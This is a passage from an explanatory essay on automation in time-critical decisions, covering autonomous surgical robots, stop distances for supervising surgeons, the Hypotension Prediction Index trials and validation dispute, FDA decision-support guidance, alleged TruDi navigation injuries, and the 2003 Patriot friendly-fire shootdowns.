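chance of completing all 17 tasks = p¹⁷

With p = 0.99, the chance of completing the operation is only 84%. For a 99% chance, p must be about 0.9994. Engineers will find it hard to build a robot that is right that often at the first attempt, but a robot that detects and corrects most of its mistakes may reach that rate.

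Eight successes are not enough to show such reliability. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. The conditions were also much easier than in a patient. The organs were outside the body, so a misplaced cut could not cause bleeding and breathing did not move the tissue. The dye changed the colour of the tissue, but real blood also flows, collects and hides the tissue beneath it.

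The robot also did not separate the gallbladder from the liver, a step that can take longer than all the others combined. In two gallbladder removals on live animals, surgeons spent 57% and 72% of the console time on this step, according to figures in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026). Those surgeons controlled humanoid robots remotely, so the robots made no surgical decisions.

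SRT-H was slower than a human surgeon but achieved results comparable to an expert's, Rosen writes in *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, an announcement from the researchers' own university. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, accurately called the work "a proof of concept".

### Levels of autonomy and the first patients

Specialists rank surgical robots by how much they do without the surgeon. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* sets out five levels.

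| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement |
| 2. Task autonomy | The robot does particular subtasks under supervision |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot does whole tasks, and the surgeon can intervene |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot does a complete procedure with minimal intervention |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot operates without any human involvement |

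Of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, 86% are at level 1 of autonomy and 6% at level 3. A machine can reach a high level without making difficult decisions. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery at level 4 because the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence after the surgeon has set the parameters and secured the eye. Robots that mill bone for an implant work in a similar way. A plan made before surgery remains valid for bone, but soft tissue changes shape as soon as an instrument touches it. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) notes that autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research.

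Cataract surgery, which replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one, is among the first soft-tissue operations on patients to include supervised automation. In October 2025 Horizon Surgical Systems announced the results of ten operations with its Polaris robot. Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that the surgeon, Uday Devgan, fully controlled the robot in five of them and partly controlled and partly supervised it in the other five. The robot has a camera and a scanner that images the layers of the eye, and its software identifies the tissues to guide the arms.

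The claim that there were no adverse events comes from the company, which UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* describes as a spin-off from the University of California, Los Angeles. Devgan also called the outcomes "excellent". Results from ten patients without a comparison group can show that the operation is possible, but hardly that it is as safe as a normal one. Krader does not specify which steps the robot performed under supervision, so it is hard to tell how much the robot decided.

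By June 2026 the company had added a second arm that works inside the eye. Devgan told Krader that he was "100% certain" he would see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career. Devgan works with the robot, and ten operations do little to support his prediction.

### Bleeding, breathing animals

Animal trials have gone further than human trials. Before SRT-H, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together pieces of bowel in four live pigs. Its stitches were more evenly spaced than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. STAR relied on markers and on planning rules that engineers had written.

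In a preprint from September 2026, Yee and colleagues report that a learned policy removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. Several of the researchers work for the company Rosota. The team trained the policy on 849 recordings of a surgeon using ordinary hand-held instruments to operate on four other rabbits. The robot grasped and lifted the appendix, then cut through it with an electrically heated instrument. This took 15 to 34 seconds in each of the three animals, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments during that time. All the rabbits survived the week of observation.

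The surgeon still had to press a key to mark each new phase of the operation, because a separate program meant to recognise the phase from the camera picture agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety program stopped one arm near its joint limits before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand.

The researchers had first compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator. In one series, versions that predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately were less safe. As the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed too far from its entry point in the abdominal wall rose from 6% to 69%. Developers therefore cannot judge a policy's safety by how closely it imitates recorded surgeons.

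Delay also affected this robot, even though it stood next to the animal. During the first recordings, the sensor that measured an instrument's depth lagged about a third of a second behind the sensors that measured its angle. When the researchers trained the policy without correcting this lag, it lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated runs, compared with 81% after the correction.

### Distance, scarcity and speed

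These results offer some support for autonomy where distance rules out direct control. Nobody has shown that a robot can perform a whole operation on a person, but SRT-H and the rabbit trial suggest that a robot could carry out a step once a surgeon has chosen it. Remote surgery on the Moon would need that level of autonomy, but the longer delay to Mars would require much more.

A shortage of surgeons could be another reason for autonomy. Someone with a burst appendix in a remote town needs surgery quickly, even though each cut can tolerate a short delay, and may have no surgeon within reach. Remote surgery already solves part of this problem, because most places on Earth with a good connection are within about 200 ms of a surgeon. But it still requires one surgeon per patient, and the trials kept another in reserve. Autonomy would save surgeons' time only if one surgeon could safely supervise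 several robots, which none of these trials tested. Devgan sees the value of robots in bringing every surgeon up to the level of the best, and does not expect robots to relieve the shortage by replacing surgeons.

No one has yet shown that speed justifies delegating surgical decisions to a robot. SRT-H was slower than a surgeon, and the robot in the rabbit trial probably was too. The surgeon's recorded attempts lasted less than ten seconds on average, though most were rehearsals without the electric current. The surgeon had time to make each decision in these operations, so they did not meet the first two conditions for delegation, that the decision cannot wait and that no person can make it in time. Sudden bleeding might be different, but someone would have to show that a robot controls it faster or better than the surgeon at the table.

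### What a supervising surgeon can stop

A surgeon who watches an autonomous robot is on the loop and can stop it. But the instrument keeps moving until the stop takes effect:

distance travelled = speed × (round-trip latency + reaction time + machine response)

The robot in the rabbit trial had a speed limit of 50 mm a second. Its arms responded to a command after 85 ms and then approached the commanded position gradually, with a lag of 205 ms. If a stop signal works like any other command and the surgeon reacts in 0.23 seconds, as in a simple reaction test, an instrument moving at the speed limit travels 50 × (0.23 + 0.085 + 0.205) = 26 mm before it stops. If the surgeon needs a full second to recognise that something is wrong, it travels about 65 mm. A latency of 164 ms, for a supervisor on another continent, adds 8 mm to either distance, and the delay for a supervisor on Earth watching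 a robot on the Moon adds 130 mm.

A separate brake could shorten these distances, but even a shorter distance could still matter because the ducts and vessels in such operations are only a few millimetres wide. Slowing the robot helps more. At 5 mm a second, the instrument travels 2.6 mm after a quick reaction and 6.5 mm after a slow one. In most operations, taking a few extra seconds to approach carefully does the patient little harm.

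Yee and colleagues relied on automatic limits to guard against the fastest errors. The robot had to stop if its shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the entry point, and the largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 mm. The policy could switch on the cutting current only if its request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator-controlled interlock allowed it. The current was on for 3 to 4.6 seconds in each animal, so the surgeon had time to interrupt a cut but could not undo it.

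It would be safer for the robot to ask for approval before every irreversible action. It could close its jaws on the tissue and wait with the current off while the surgeon checks that it holds the right structure. The surgeon would be on the loop during the approach, supervising and able to intervene, and in the loop for the cut, which would need approval. The only drawback would be a pause before each cut.

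Stopping can also harm the patient. An instrument that holds still may tear tissue that moves with the patient's breath, and an artery keeps bleeding if the robot stops halfway through cutting it. Stopping by default was reasonable in the rabbit trial because a surgeon stood ready to finish by hand. A robot treating an astronaut on Mars, with no surgeon present, would have to control the bleeding and close the wound before it stopped.

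## Software advice to surgeons and emergency clinicians

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves any action to the clinician. For example, a monitor may warn an anaesthetist that the patient's blood pressure is about to fall, or a screen may show a surgeon where a hidden structure lies.

The clinician is in the loop, but this protects the patient only if there is time to check the advice:

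time for checking = B − time to read the advice − time to act

The time budget, B, is the time left to check a warning after subtracting the time needed to read it and act on it. The time to act includes the wait for a treatment to work. If a warning comes five minutes ahead of the event it predicts, reading it takes ten seconds, and a drug needs two minutes to prepare and take effect, the clinician has almost three minutes for checking. If no time is left, the clinician can still accept or refuse the advice, but only based on an earlier judgement of how far to trust the software in general.

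### Predicting a fall in blood pressure

During an operation, anaesthetists monitor mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). According to *Hypotension Prediction Index and Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension*, most patients' MAP falls below 65 mmHg at least once during non-cardiac surgery, and retrospective studies link such episodes to heart attacks, kidney damage and death. Anaesthetists mostly treat the drop after it has happened.

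The Hypotension Prediction Index, a product of the company Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to give them a head start. It reads the arterial waveform, the curve that the pressure traces with each heartbeat, from a sensor in an artery or a cuff. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, describe how the developers built it. They examined 3,022 features of the curve and more than 2.6 million combinations, and kept 23. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns these into a probability:

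p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight that the developers estimated from past patients. The monitor shows the result on a scale from 0 to 100. A high score means that the patient is likely to develop hypotension, which the developers defined as a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. They trained the model on data from 5, 10 and 15 minutes before such episodes.

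An anaesthetist therefore has minutes to think, far longer than the operator of a missile battery. But the company keeps the details of the model secret, so nobody at the operating table can follow the calculation. The anaesthetist can only look for a cause independently. For example, if the amount of blood the heart pumps varies a lot from beat to beat, the patient may need fluid. Finding a cause makes the warning more credible, but the warning may still be correct if the anaesthetist finds none.

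### Less hypotension, but no fewer complications

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the randomised trials described here, which found no benefit to patients. Twenty-seven hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan treated 917 patients who were older or had serious illnesses. In one group, anaesthetists started treatment when the index was above 80 and used further measurements to choose between fluid and drugs. In the other, they used any monitoring they liked except the index. The main outcome was moderate or severe kidney injury within a week.

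| Outcome | Index (459 patients) | Usual care (458) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 28 (6.1%) | 32 (7.0%) | 0.89 (0.54 to 1.49) |
| Any complication | 146 (32%) | 136 (30%) | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.37) |
| Death within 30 days | 5 (1.1%) | 4 (0.9%) | 1.35 (0.36 to 5.10) |

Edwards had no role in running or analysing the trial, and the staff who assessed the outcomes did not know which group a patient was in. But kidney injury was rare, so the estimate of the index's effect is imprecise. If 7% of patients develop kidney injury with usual care, the interval is compatible with about 4% to 10% with the index. The researchers also did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so the trial cannot show whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without helping the patient.

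Other trials did measure blood pressure. A meta-analysis cited by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues found that patients whose treatment followed the index spent about 10 fewer minutes in hypotension (95% interval 4 to 16). Averaged over the whole operation, the depth below 65 mmHg fell by 0.21 mmHg. This reduction is real but modest, equivalent over three hours to avoiding roughly ten minutes at 4 mmHg below the limit.

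*Year in Review 2025* summarises a pilot trial with 150 lung-surgery patients. The group treated using the hypotension prediction index had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but kidney injury was no less common, affecting 5 of 75 patients compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, also found no significant difference in kidney injury (risk ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.48 to 1.36).

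Simply having a treatment protocol might explain part of the improvement in blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* tested this in head and neck surgery by including a third group, whose anaesthetists followed a protocol without the index. Patients in the index group had significantly less hypotension than those under standard care, but patients in the protocol-only group did not. This suggests that the warning itself contributed, but it is not conclusive, because a significant result for one protocol and a non-significant result for the other do not prove that the protocols differ.

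Several things could explain why less hypotension has not led to fewer complications. Low pressure may be partly a sign of how ill a patient is, in which case raising it does not treat the underlying illness. The reduction may be too small to matter, or the trials too small to detect the benefit. Early treatment may also cause harm. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, the index group spent more time with high blood pressure, probably because of overtreatment. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring* reports the same pattern in aortic surgery, though from a retrospective study.

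Evidence from outside the index also suggests that earlier treatment does not necessarily help. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) covers two randomised trials, one of which compared proactive with reactive treatment of hypotension during surgery. If treating patients before their blood pressure falls is no better than treating them promptly afterwards, even a perfect forecast would be of little use to them.

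### Does the index add anything to the current blood pressure?

Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the index may largely reproduce the MAP already shown on the monitor, because of how the developers chose the examples for training and testing it. The "event" examples came from the minutes before hypotension, whatever the blood pressure was then, while the "non-event" examples came from the middle of 30-minute periods in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg.

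Suppose that the records contain 1,000 moments with a MAP of 70, and that hypotension follows in 300 of them. A pressure of 70 therefore means a 30% risk. But the selection rule removes all 700 harmless moments because their pressure is below 75, leaving only the moments that hypotension follows. A model trained on these data learns that hypotension always follows a pressure below 75, and the other 22 features can add nothing in that range. Testing the model on data selected in the same way makes this false pattern look correct.

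The published results fit this explanation. The developers reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Their results also implied that some alarm limit would catch more than 60% of the episodes with practically no false alarms, which is hard to believe of any medical forecast. One later study avoided the biased selection and found an AUC of 0.768, but it included only 77 episodes.

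The selection also makes it hard to tell how often an alarm is right. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of episodes and stays silent in 80% of other moments. If researchers test it on equal numbers of each, 80% of its alarms are correct. If hypotension follows only one moment in ten, as it might in an operating room, 1,000 moments produce 80 true alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% are correct. Published figures for the share of the index's alarms that are correct range from 12.6% to 93.2% at different alarm limits, and Enevoldsen and Vistisen warn against reading either figure as the risk for a continuously monitored patient.

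In the original paper, the developers had defended leaving out cases in which the pressure ended up in a "grey zone" between 65 and 75 mmHg. They argued that alarms in such cases were not an important limitation and might even be useful, since the pressure was fairly low anyway. This reasonably answers the criticism that such alarms are simply wrong, although according to a later review they could lead to overtreatment. It does not address the criticism that an anaesthetist could get the same warning from the MAP.

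Davies and colleagues provide better support for the index. They compared it directly with MAP and found an AUC of 0.926 for the index and 0.807 for MAP. Enevoldsen and Vistisen reply that the index's curve has the shape that biased selection produces, while MAP's curve does not, and that the description of the methods is too brief to explain this difference. In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues later followed patients prospectively and found the index no better than a simple MAP threshold.

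The two critics, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), still called the index unvalidated in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* that the reliability of the earlier validation studies was debated.

The criticism does not invalidate the trial results on hypotension. Anaesthetists who respond to an alarm at a MAP of about 72 may well prevent more hypotension than those who wait for 65. But they could set such an alarm on an ordinary monitor and know exactly why it sounded.

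### Guidance in live operating video

Surgeons who work through a small camera see a flat picture, and smoke from cutting instruments can hide the tissue. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, reports that the FDA has authorised a system called TESSA for keyhole surgery on joints. TESSA builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy from a scan made before the operation and lays it over the live video.

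The day before an operation, a surgeon can compare the model with the scan without time pressure. During the operation, the main risk is that a correct model appears in the wrong place. If the alignment is off by 2 mm, and the overlay lags by a tenth of a second while the camera moves at 20 mm a second, the two errors can add up to 4 mm. The surgeon will notice this where the overlay should follow a visible edge of bone, but it is much harder to notice for a structure hidden behind other tissue, where the overlay would be most useful.

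Other programs, mostly in research, colour the tissue in the picture to show where it is safe or dangerous to cut. A single accuracy figure for such a program can mislead. If the dangerous zone fills 5% of the picture, a program that marks everything as safe is 95% accurate but useless. The share of dangerous tissue that the program marks as dangerous matters more. A false warning makes the surgeon stop and look, but a false "safe" is much worse because it may lead to a cut through a duct or an artery.

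Surgeons can usually pause before such a cut, so time pressure rarely forces them to trust the program's colours. A sensible default is to leave tissue uncoloured when the program is uncertain, provided surgeons learn to read "uncoloured" as unknown, not safe.

Neurosurgeons have also begun to use AI tools. *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a London team used one while removing a tumour from the base of a man's brain. The operation went well, but one success is very little evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

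### Automation bias under time pressure

Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). The FDA holds that urgency makes the bias worse because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single source from 2004.

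The FDA's explanation is plausible, but people in a hurry might also ignore a screen and fall back on habit. An experiment can separate these effects only if it varies both the time available and whether the advice is right, and also includes clinicians who get no advice:

automation bias = error rate with wrong advice − error rate without advice

Suppose that clinicians without advice make errors in 20% of cases with plenty of time and 35% when rushed. With wrong advice, the rates are 30% and 60%. The bias is then 10 percentage points with plenty of time and 25 when rushed, so time pressure increases it by 15 points. Comparing only the clinicians who received wrong advice would give an increase of 30 points, because it would include the 15 points that rushing adds even without advice.

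The trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index offer only indirect evidence. In the head and neck trial, adherence to the index protocol was 70.6%, so anaesthetists did not follow the software blindly, but this figure does not show whether they were right to depart from it. In the smaller trial, anaesthetists were treating patients under a protocol they had agreed to in advance, so the additional high blood pressure is not necessarily a sign of bias, although it resembles an error of commission.

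### When US law treats advice as a medical device

US law draws a line between software that a clinician can check and software that the clinician has to trust. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices. The software must pass all four tests, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

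1. **Inputs.** It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. **Information.** It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendation.** It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

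The Hypotension Prediction Index fails the inputs test because it analyses a waveform, and so does software that interprets operating video. Both are therefore devices, however much time the clinician has. The time available affects the classification mainly for programs that work from records, such as one that reads a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and recommends a drug.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software for time-critical decisions failed two tests because of its urgency. It failed the recommendation test because, in the agency's view, a clinician without time to consider alternatives is being directed rather than advised. It failed the independent-review test because a clinician in a hurry is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to examine the basis of the advice.

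On 6 January 2026 the FDA removed most of the wording on time from the recommendation test and moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review test. On 29 January it reissued the document and deleted a leftover reference. The independent-review test still includes the sentence about insufficient time. The document also still includes many examples of regulated software, such as alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and programs that decide whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger hospital.

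The guidance also contains pairs of products that differ mainly in urgency. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for the products on the left.

| Lenient treatment | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
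| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

Lawyers read the January revision differently. Cooley, writing before the correction, concluded that the FDA now considered time under both tests. The National Law Review noticed that one reference to time remained under the recommendation test and suspected an oversight. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) described a more hands-off approach that would let more products reach the market without FDA review. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advised companies to still expect regulation of software that issues time-critical directives.

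The 29 January correction supports the suspicion of an oversight. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that urgency now counts only under Criterion 4, the independent-review test. Some confusion remains, because several examples still list urgency among the reasons a product fails "Criterion 3 or 4" without matching it to either Criterion 4 or Criterion 3, the recommendation test.

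The change has little effect on urgent software because a product must pass all four tests. The main loosening is for software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the product passes the other tests, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Urgent products cannot benefit because they still fail the test of independent review. McDermott Will & Schulte is therefore right about much ordinary decision support, but Katten is right about emergencies.

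The guidance does not define "time-critical" in minutes or hours, so it is less clear how urgent a decision must be. The FDA says it regulates the 24-hour prediction because the clinician lacks time to consider its basis. This is hard to accept as a general claim, since a doctor with a day's warning can usually spend ten minutes reading. It makes sense only if a high score requires immediate action. At the briefing the FDA conceded that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the test, and that neither an alarm nor use in acute care automatically makes software a device. A developer can therefore argue about how much time the clinician actually has, which is the right question.

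Regulation allows hospitals to use software that gives urgent advice. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced FDA clearance for software that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. The reason for the rule is that somebody should check the software beforehand if the clinician has no time to check its advice.

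The agency is also considering how to assess devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA paper from August, not yet policy, that would rank these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Time pressure would matter to both rankings, because it leaves the supervising clinician less able to intervene and makes a wrong output more likely to reach the patient.

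### Alleged injuries in sinus surgery

The effectiveness of the checks before sale is disputed, and the TruDi Navigation System has become the best-known example. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during operations on the sinuses, which are close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm.

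According to Babel's *Reuters*, which summarises an investigation by that news agency, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the three years before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten patients were hurt. In many of the alleged errors, the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were, according to The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients*. The reported injuries include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a puncture of the base of the skull, and two strokes after damage to an artery.

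None of this proves that the algorithm hurt anyone. The reports are unconfirmed, may be incomplete, and do not establish the cause of an accident. An increase in reports could also reflect more operations or more attention to the product. Without the number of operations before and after 2021, nobody can tell whether the rate went up.

Both stroke patients have sued, Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*. One alleges that during a 2022 operation the system misled the surgeon, who then injured a carotid artery. The other alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies both sets of allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system and the injuries. The lawsuits were ongoing when Tangermann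 wrote.

If the allegations are true, the surgeons lacked independent information more than they lacked time. A surgeon can stop an instrument in the sinus and look again, but the camera may not show an artery behind bone, and a second look at the same wrong display would repeat the error. A useful check would have been to touch the instrument to a landmark whose position the surgeon already knew and see whether the display showed it there.

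Babel reports that most AI devices reach the US market without tests on patients, because manufacturers can refer to earlier devices, including ones without AI. The Week cites research that links at least 60 AI-assisted devices to 182 recalls, of which 43% came within a year of authorisation. A recall can show that monitoring after sale works, and it does not mean that a patient was injured. But early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before clinicians began to rely on the devices.

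## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003

Clinicians can often take a few minutes to look for the cause of a software warning they doubt, but the crew of a Patriot battery, a US Army unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft, may have a minute or less. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard, although the Patriot crews had the authority to prevent both launches.

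### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where its operators sit. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force decides when they may fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the decision cycle. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the system identifies a target.

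1. The radar scans the sky, and the computer follows each object it detects as a "track".
2. The computer compares the track's flight path and other features with stored criteria. It classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals), and displays the matching symbol.
3. The battery sends a coded radio query, known as IFF for "identification friend or foe". Equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.
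4. The operators add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement, which define when they may fire.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
6. The interceptor flies to the target. An operator can still abort it on the way.

Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop. Automatic mode puts the human on the loop, provided that there is time to step in.

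The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once people gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer controlled the battle almost entirely. Hawley considers this reasonable for a nuclear war, but not for the lower airspace in which Patriot works, where the computer is much more likely to misidentify something. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the Gulf War of 1991, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

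The time available to the crew depends heavily on when the radar detects the missile. Without air resistance, a ballistic missile with a range of 150 km would fly for √(2 × 150,000 / 9.8), or about 175 seconds, and reach a height of 37.5 km halfway. Suppose the battery must hit it at least 15 km up, in case it carries a chemical warhead, and the interceptor takes 20 seconds to get there.

| Where the radar detects the missile | Time until it falls to 15 km | Left for the crew |
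|---|---|---|
| At its highest point, 37.5 km | 68 s | 48 s |
| On the way down, at 30 km | 29 s | 9 s |
| On the way down, at 25 km | 17 s | Nothing: 3 s short |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why the argument for automation is so strong here. Even the 48 seconds in the first row allow only one careful judgement. If five missiles arrive together, operators who consider them one at a time have less than ten seconds for each.

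### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a nearby battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

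The British inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It listed eight contributory factors, several of which determined what the operators could know.

The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The operators saw only the resulting symbol, which looked the same whether a track fit the criteria closely or barely.

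Both identification codes failed. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but if a power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft could not have replied in Mode 1 either, so the second code would not have been an independent check.

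The battery was also largely cut off because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit worked alone, not that a computer was in charge. The inquiry judged that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the operators recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

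According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which may well have made the next alarm more believable.

Following their procedures, the crew treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of danger. That sign is weaker when many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles. If IFF failed on one flight in 1,000, 41 friendly flights and nine missiles would give no reply, so 82% of the objects that gave no reply would be friendly. The missiles then have to be distinguished from the aircraft by flight path, and the criteria for doing so were too loose that night.

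If the crew had waited briefly, the Tornado would probably have survived. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Implanted defibrillators became safer for a similar reason, when doctors programmed them to wait and check the rhythm again. But a needless wait does a defibrillator patient little harm, whereas if the Patriot crew had waited and the target had been an anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and killed them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

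It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes a crew that decided to launch, while Hawley and the Defense Science Board describe Patriot operations in Iraq as largely automatic. Either the operators were in the loop and approved the computer's mistake, or they failed to veto it, but they lacked the same information in both cases.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

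After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this precaution failed in April:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". The director wanted only to prepare for a launch.
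3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that turns on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by collision. There was no ballistic missile where it looked, but it found an F/A-18 and hit it.

The pilot, Nathan White, was on his way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported.

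No interceptor would have flown without the director's order, so a person did take the decisive step. But the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director meant the order to prepare the batteries, but in automatic mode it caused them to fire. Commanders had tried to add human approval with a switch designed for something else, and the automatic mode gave people few other chances to influence an engagement.

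IFF could hardly have helped in this case, because neither a false track nor a missile can answer a query. The lack of a reply would have been consistent with the mistaken classification of the track as a missile. The operators needed to know whether the object existed. A second radar in another place might have helped them find out, if the battery had been able to compare that radar's data with its own.

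Hawley does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. An Army board nevertheless concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted.

In another incident, the pilot of an American F-16 decided to attack a Patriot radar after the battery mistakenly tracked the fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says only that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy one. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not explain what the pilot's instruments displayed or how much time the pilot had. Like the Tornado's attackers, a pilot who believes a missile battery is about to fire has a strong reason not to wait, so the Patriot system's error may have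 frightened the pilot into mistakenly attacking a friendly radar.

### A veto without the means to use it

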